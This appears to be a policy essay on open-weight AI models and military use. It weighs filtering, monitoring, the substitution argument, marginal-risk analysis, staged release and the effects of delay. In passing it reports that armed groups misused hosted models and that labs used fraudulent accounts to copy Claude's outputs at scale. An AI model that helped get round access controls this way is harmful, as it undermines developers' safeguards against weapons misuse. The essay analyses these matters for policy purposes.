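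Even an accurate filter mostly flags innocent people, because weapons work is so rare. Suppose a hypothetical host handles 10 million conversations a day and 20 of them concern illegal weapons. A filter that catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest would produce 18 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms, and staff would have to read them all to find the 18. Anthropic saw a similar pattern when it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states. It found about 35 research projects, and most were ordinary civilian science.

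Anthropic thinks hosts will have to keep some records and check who their users are before giving them access to a model's most sensitive biological capabilities. The same approach would suit weapons work, where a bomb-disposal unit and a militia might ask identical questions. It works best for people with a recognized employer, because a freelance drone engineer or a student at a little-known university would find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose.

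Monitoring open-weight models imposes similar burdens for less benefit. Registration takes a few days and requires people to give their names to a foreign company. Some honest applicants will be refused without an explanation. Checks by cloud providers would affect every small business that rents chips to fine-tune a model. An army that already has the weights and its own computers would not have to register or pass these checks.

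## Whether withholding weights would change military use

License terms, refusals and monitoring all weaken once a model leaves its developer's servers. The developer fully controls only the decision to publish the weights. The effect of withholding them depends on what else a military could use.

### The substitution argument

Supporters of open release often argue that withholding a model achieves little, because a military denied one model will use another. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* made this case after the news about ChatBIT. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had called for a bill that could have stopped American developers from publishing weights. The article replied that China already had models as good as American ones, and that the Llama model used for ChatBIT was "ancient by AI standards".

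Later events fit the argument. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories first built on Llama, then developed their own models. Later in the month that the ChatBIT story appeared, DeepSeek announced R1-Lite, which scored 52.5 percent on advanced mathematics problems, compared with 44.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview (The Diplomat, 2024). A few months later, Chinese military tenders were naming DeepSeek.

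By December 2025 an army could choose from powerful models published by more than a dozen Chinese organizations. Meinhardt and colleagues found that 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above gpt-oss-120b, then the top American open model, on a leaderboard where users vote for the better answer. The votes may exaggerate the Chinese lead, since only three of the listed models beat gpt-oss-120b on an index of ten tests.

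But this sequence doesn't prove that withholding Llama would have changed nothing, because Chinese researchers still had access to it despite Meta's ban. Haver's study for Recorded Future (2025) found that the Chinese army was very likely using foreign models, including Meta's, alongside domestic ones. The move to DeepSeek therefore shows that military buyers wanted a better model when one appeared, but not how they would have managed without Llama in 2023, when the Chinese alternatives were weaker.

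The release of Llama's weights may also have helped Chinese laboratories develop substitutes for it. They gained experience by building on Llama, and "DeepSeek-70B" is a retrained Llama. If Meta had kept the weights private from the start, some Chinese models might have arrived later, though nobody can tell how much later.

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is a better test because a military did stop using a model. The department needed a little over seven months to replace Claude, even with a large budget and several willing suppliers. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026) describes an uneven process. In mid-July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by September 1, but within a month it told them to disregard the order for now. The National Security Agency kept its access to Anthropic's Mythos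 model throughout. Its senior officials argued that finding and fixing flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without it. The Pentagon could use another model for most work, but it was much less willing to give up the best one.

Militaries can also copy some of what a hosted model does. According to the Reuters review of Chinese military papers, as carried by MyJoyOnline, researchers in the Chinese army's Unit 96941 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarize software code. They then trained a domestic model on the summaries so that it could process sensitive code inside military networks. Models made this way acquire only selected skills and remain weaker than the originals. Copying on a larger scale also takes organization that an armed group could hardly match. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude,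 according to another article from Just Security.

### Marginal risk

The substitution argument is a simple form of a method that *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts from threat analysis in computer security. The method has six steps for assessing an open model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what people could already do with hosted models, web searches and older tools. The right-hand column below applies the steps to a case the paper does not consider, an armed group that wants software to steer a drone into a vehicle.

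| Step | What the analyst asks | Armed group building drone guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources? | A few programmers with commercial drones |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | Pilots already fly such attacks by video link |
| Existing defenses | What protects people now? | Jamming, nets, guns and controls on parts |
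| Evidence of marginal risk | What does the open model add? | Kimi K3's code rarely hit anything in simulation, but nobody has tested teams of people with and without it |
| Ease of defense | Can defenders adapt? | Jamming works less well on a drone that needs no pilot |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make the answer wrong? | Fine-tuning, a better model, or an expert who joins the group |

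Current evidence suggests that K3 adds little to such a group's ability to guide drones. It could add more to the group's ability to find people from their posts, a task on which K3 came much closer to the best hosted models.

The comparison can also use a hosted model as its baseline. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe, because their safeguards fail too. The Yemeni rocket cell, for example, used Claude for a good deal of work before Anthropic banned the cell. The marginal risk of publishing Claude's weights would have been whatever the cell could have done with them after the ban.

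Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects such as phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Six of the seven left out part of the analysis, so they could not show that open models had increased the risk. None of the seven concerned conventional weapons. The paper's 25 authors included employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open release, though most worked elsewhere.

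Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases themselves. They found that the marginal risk was considerable for fake sexual images of real people and low for the automated search for software flaws. The second finding now looks outdated. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a report that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Kapoor and colleagues had expected their assessments to change as models improved, but a developer can't take back published weights when that happens.

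The method influenced OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss, which gave more weight than in earlier releases to what Wallace and colleagues call "differential harm", the change in harm relative to existing technology. For lack of evidence, the US government also declined to restrict open weights in 2024, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them, as Toh and Jain (2026) recount in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

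Later critics accept the idea of marginal risk but question how developers use it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still don't compare a model systematically with existing ones, and that a comparison on release day can't determine how much harm will follow, because users keep fine-tuning the model. Its own remedy has a gap, because it reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best hosted ones, and open models have usually been somewhat behind.

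Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their method. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits or count what people lose when a developer withholds a model. It can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and it doesn't get companies to coordinate. The last limit matters most for military use, because each developer can correctly conclude that holding back alone would achieve little.

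### The case for holding back the most capable models

A developer that withholds a model can publish it next year, but one that publishes it can't withdraw it. That asymmetry gives waiting a value even when the developer doubts that the model is dangerous. A simplified calculation shows when waiting is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that publication would cause serious harm, *q* the chance that a six-month delay would let someone discover and prevent that harm, *H* the size of the harm, and *b* the benefit that users lose for each month of delay. Waiting pays if

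*p × q × H > 6 × b*

If *p* is 5 percent and *q* is 20 percent, for example, the harm has to be more than 600 times the monthly benefit. To account for marginal risk, *H* should include only harm that a substitute wouldn't cause anyway. If nobody tests the model or builds defenses during the delay, *q* is zero and the delay only postpones the harm. Postponement can still matter when the harm is a series of attacks, since each month without them has value.

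Small armed groups are the main reason to restrict access. A large state can train its own models, order one from a domestic company or copy a hosted one, while a small group has to use what others publish. If no developer published a model that could write reliable guidance software, such a group would depend on hosted services that could ban it, on stolen weights or on its own programmers.

But a small group does have substitutes as long as any capable developer publishes its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives an example from outside conventional weapons. Anthropic had flagged its hosted Claude Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 wasn't necessarily as dangerous.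 But a company can't protect anyone by being cautious if a competitor publishes an equivalent model.

China may eventually release fewer open-weight models. On October 16, 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but exempts access through websites and APIs and technology already public through open-source releases. So models that people have already downloaded would stay in use.

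Some Chinese scholars want to go further. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a three-tier proposal by Chen Bing of Nankai University. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators, face export controls and security assessments for frontier technology, and in principle keep technology central to national security closed. As of August, this was still a discussion among scholars and in official media. Such a policy would not restrain the Chinese army, which could get the closed models from Chinese companies. It would mostly affect armed groups and the armies of countries without a leading AI developer.

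### Between publishing and withholding

A developer can publish in stages, first offering a hosted version and releasing the weights later if nothing alarming turns up. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3, but the two releases were only 11 days apart, which gave two governments enough time to test its hacking ability but little time to act on the results. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss to do more safety testing, which Özcan and colleagues considered a useful precedent. A longer hosted stage would also show the developer how people misuse the model, although a careful military user would wait for the weights.

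Vetted downloads give the weights only to approved people. Özcan and colleagues suggest modeling these on medical databases such as the UK Biobank, which share sensitive data with researchers who accept security rules. For other researchers they propose sandboxes, where people can experiment with a model without getting its weights. Meta vetted applicants for the first Llama, but someone leaked the weights within about a week. A scheme with fewer recipients and better security might last longer, but a single leak would still make the weights public.

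Toh and Jain propose that regulators, rather than developers, decide who gets which models. Small educational models would be open to everyone, more capable ones would require registration, and the most capable would not be downloadable. Regulators would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its purpose and safety record, and its highest score would determine its tier. A model offered for use in defense would automatically belong in the top tier.

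That rule would miss most military repurposing. OpenAI offered gpt-oss for general use, and EdgeRunner later turned it into a military model. The rule would put EdgeRunner's version in the top tier, but only after the weights of the original were public. To classify such a model correctly before its release, the regulator would have to consider what someone could make of it, which would again require worst-case testing.

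Developers most often compromise by publishing only their smaller models. OpenAI's open models are weaker than its hosted ones, and Alibaba has published most of the Qwen family but kept Qwen 3 Max closed. This limits demanding work such as planning and large software projects, but it does much less to limit drones, which can carry only small models anyway. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing China's biggest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use them at a threatening scale. Zhipu benefits from that view, but few armed groups own the servers that a very large model needs.

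### The case for openness

Much of what outsiders know about AI safeguards comes from open weights. TamperBench tried to retrain 21 models, which required access to their weights. Kapoor and colleagues add that scientists need permanent copies of a model to repeat an experiment, and companies regularly retire hosted models. But many questions about what a model learned also require the training data, which most developers keep private.

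Open weights also protect users from losing a supplier. The June export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 cut off foreign users (RANE, 2026). The government had lifted the controls by early July (FDD, *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector*, 2026), but a foreign hospital or army that relied on the model would have had to stop work in the meantime. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter that Microsoft (2026) also published, argues that open weights keep organizations from being locked into one provider, though it concedes that they carry "real and distinct risks". Nvidia sells chips for running such models.

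The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, doubts that this amounts to independence, because a European government that adopts Chinese open models exchanges one dependency for another. The new dependency is milder in one respect, since DeepSeek can stop publishing new models but can't switch off the copies people already have. The government would still rely on China for improvements, and it would have to trust weights that nobody can fully inspect.

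GovAI applies this concern to the US military's drones. The leading American companies don't prioritize versions of their models that run efficiently on small computers, and may refuse to put models in combat zones where an enemy could steal them. GovAI warns that the military may therefore have to choose between Chinese models, which could contain unacceptable vulnerabilities, and American ones that may be worse.

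This is a good argument for supplying the military with better American models, but a weaker one for publishing their weights. GovAI itself recommends that companies consider building efficient models for the military to buy and giving vetted defense firms coding tools with fewer restrictions. A company could do both without giving its weights to anyone else. Publishing the weights would, however, let small contractors use them without asking, as EdgeRunner did. Privately supplied weights could also leak once the model is aboard drones, because an enemy that captures a drone may be able to copy them.

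The main objection to supplying militaries with models is that it speeds up the use of autonomous weapons. A better onboard model would make commanders willing to let drones do more without a pilot, and opponents would respond with autonomous drones of their own. GovAI accepts these concerns as valid and asks companies to weigh them against the danger of American forces relying on worse or Chinese models. It could reply that armies will field autonomous drones anyway, and that drones with unreliable models are more likely to hit the wrong people. But drones with more reliable models could still kill more people overall if armies used them far more often.

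The warning also assumes a race in which it is hard to measure who is ahead. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that the figures come from companies that profit from the race. The same January memo orders the Pentagon to design its systems so that it can replace components "at commercial velocity". If it succeeds, the military will depend less on any one model, and the lack of an American open model will matter less.

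The objection applies more strongly to publishing a model than to supplying it privately. A company that sells an AI model for drones to the Pentagon speeds up one military's program, but publishing the model speeds up everyone's, including those of groups that would never agree to keep a person in charge of attacks.

### What a six-month delay would do

Suppose an American developer has a model as good as the best hosted ones and postpones publishing it by six months. The delay affects a user only until that user gets an equally good model elsewhere:

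*actual delay = six months, or the time until an equal model is available elsewhere, whichever is shorter*

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had lagged the best hosted ones by an average of four months. We therefore assume that if an American developer withholds a model's weights, another developer will have an equal model after four months and would normally publish it at once. We also assume that the American developer will supply the Pentagon in the meantime, and that a rival state can get models from its own companies even if they don't publish them.

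| User | Delay if one developer waits | Delay if every developer waits six months |
|---|---|---|
| Approved military | None | None |
| Rival state | 4 months | 4 months |
| Small armed group | 4 months | 6 months |

If every developer waits, the second one wouldn't publish until month ten, and the armed group would already have the original model by month six. Coordination therefore delays the group by two more months but does not delay the rival state any further.

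The result depends heavily on the four-month estimate. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't prepare for. With the longer lag, both the rival state and the armed group would be delayed by the full six months even if only one developer waited. If that developer's model only matched the best open ones, the delay would be close to zero for everyone.

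The approved military avoids a loss only if it has a contract that gives it what it needs. A contractor like EdgeRunner needs the weights to retrain the model, so a hosted version would not help it. If its customers refused Chinese models, it would have to wait the full six months, longer than the Chinese army would. A friendly country's army without a contract could be in the same position.

A four-month delay would hardly disrupt a rival state's plans. Most Chinese military AI tenders allow three to six months for delivery, and a contractor can build the system around an older model and swap in a newer one later. The army would have somewhat worse software in the meantime. It might also shorten the delay by training a model on the hosted version's answers.

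The delay could matter most for the armed group. The best hosted models were far better than Kimi K3 at writing guidance software for a simulated drone, so publishing the weights of one of them could give the group an ability it doesn't have. But publication might make no difference if the group lacks the hardware or the skill to use the code.

Some defenders can also do more with the time than others. A software company with early access to the model can find and fix many flaws within weeks. An army that needs new defenses against self-guided drones has to choose, buy and distribute equipment, and after six months it might have protected only its most important bases.
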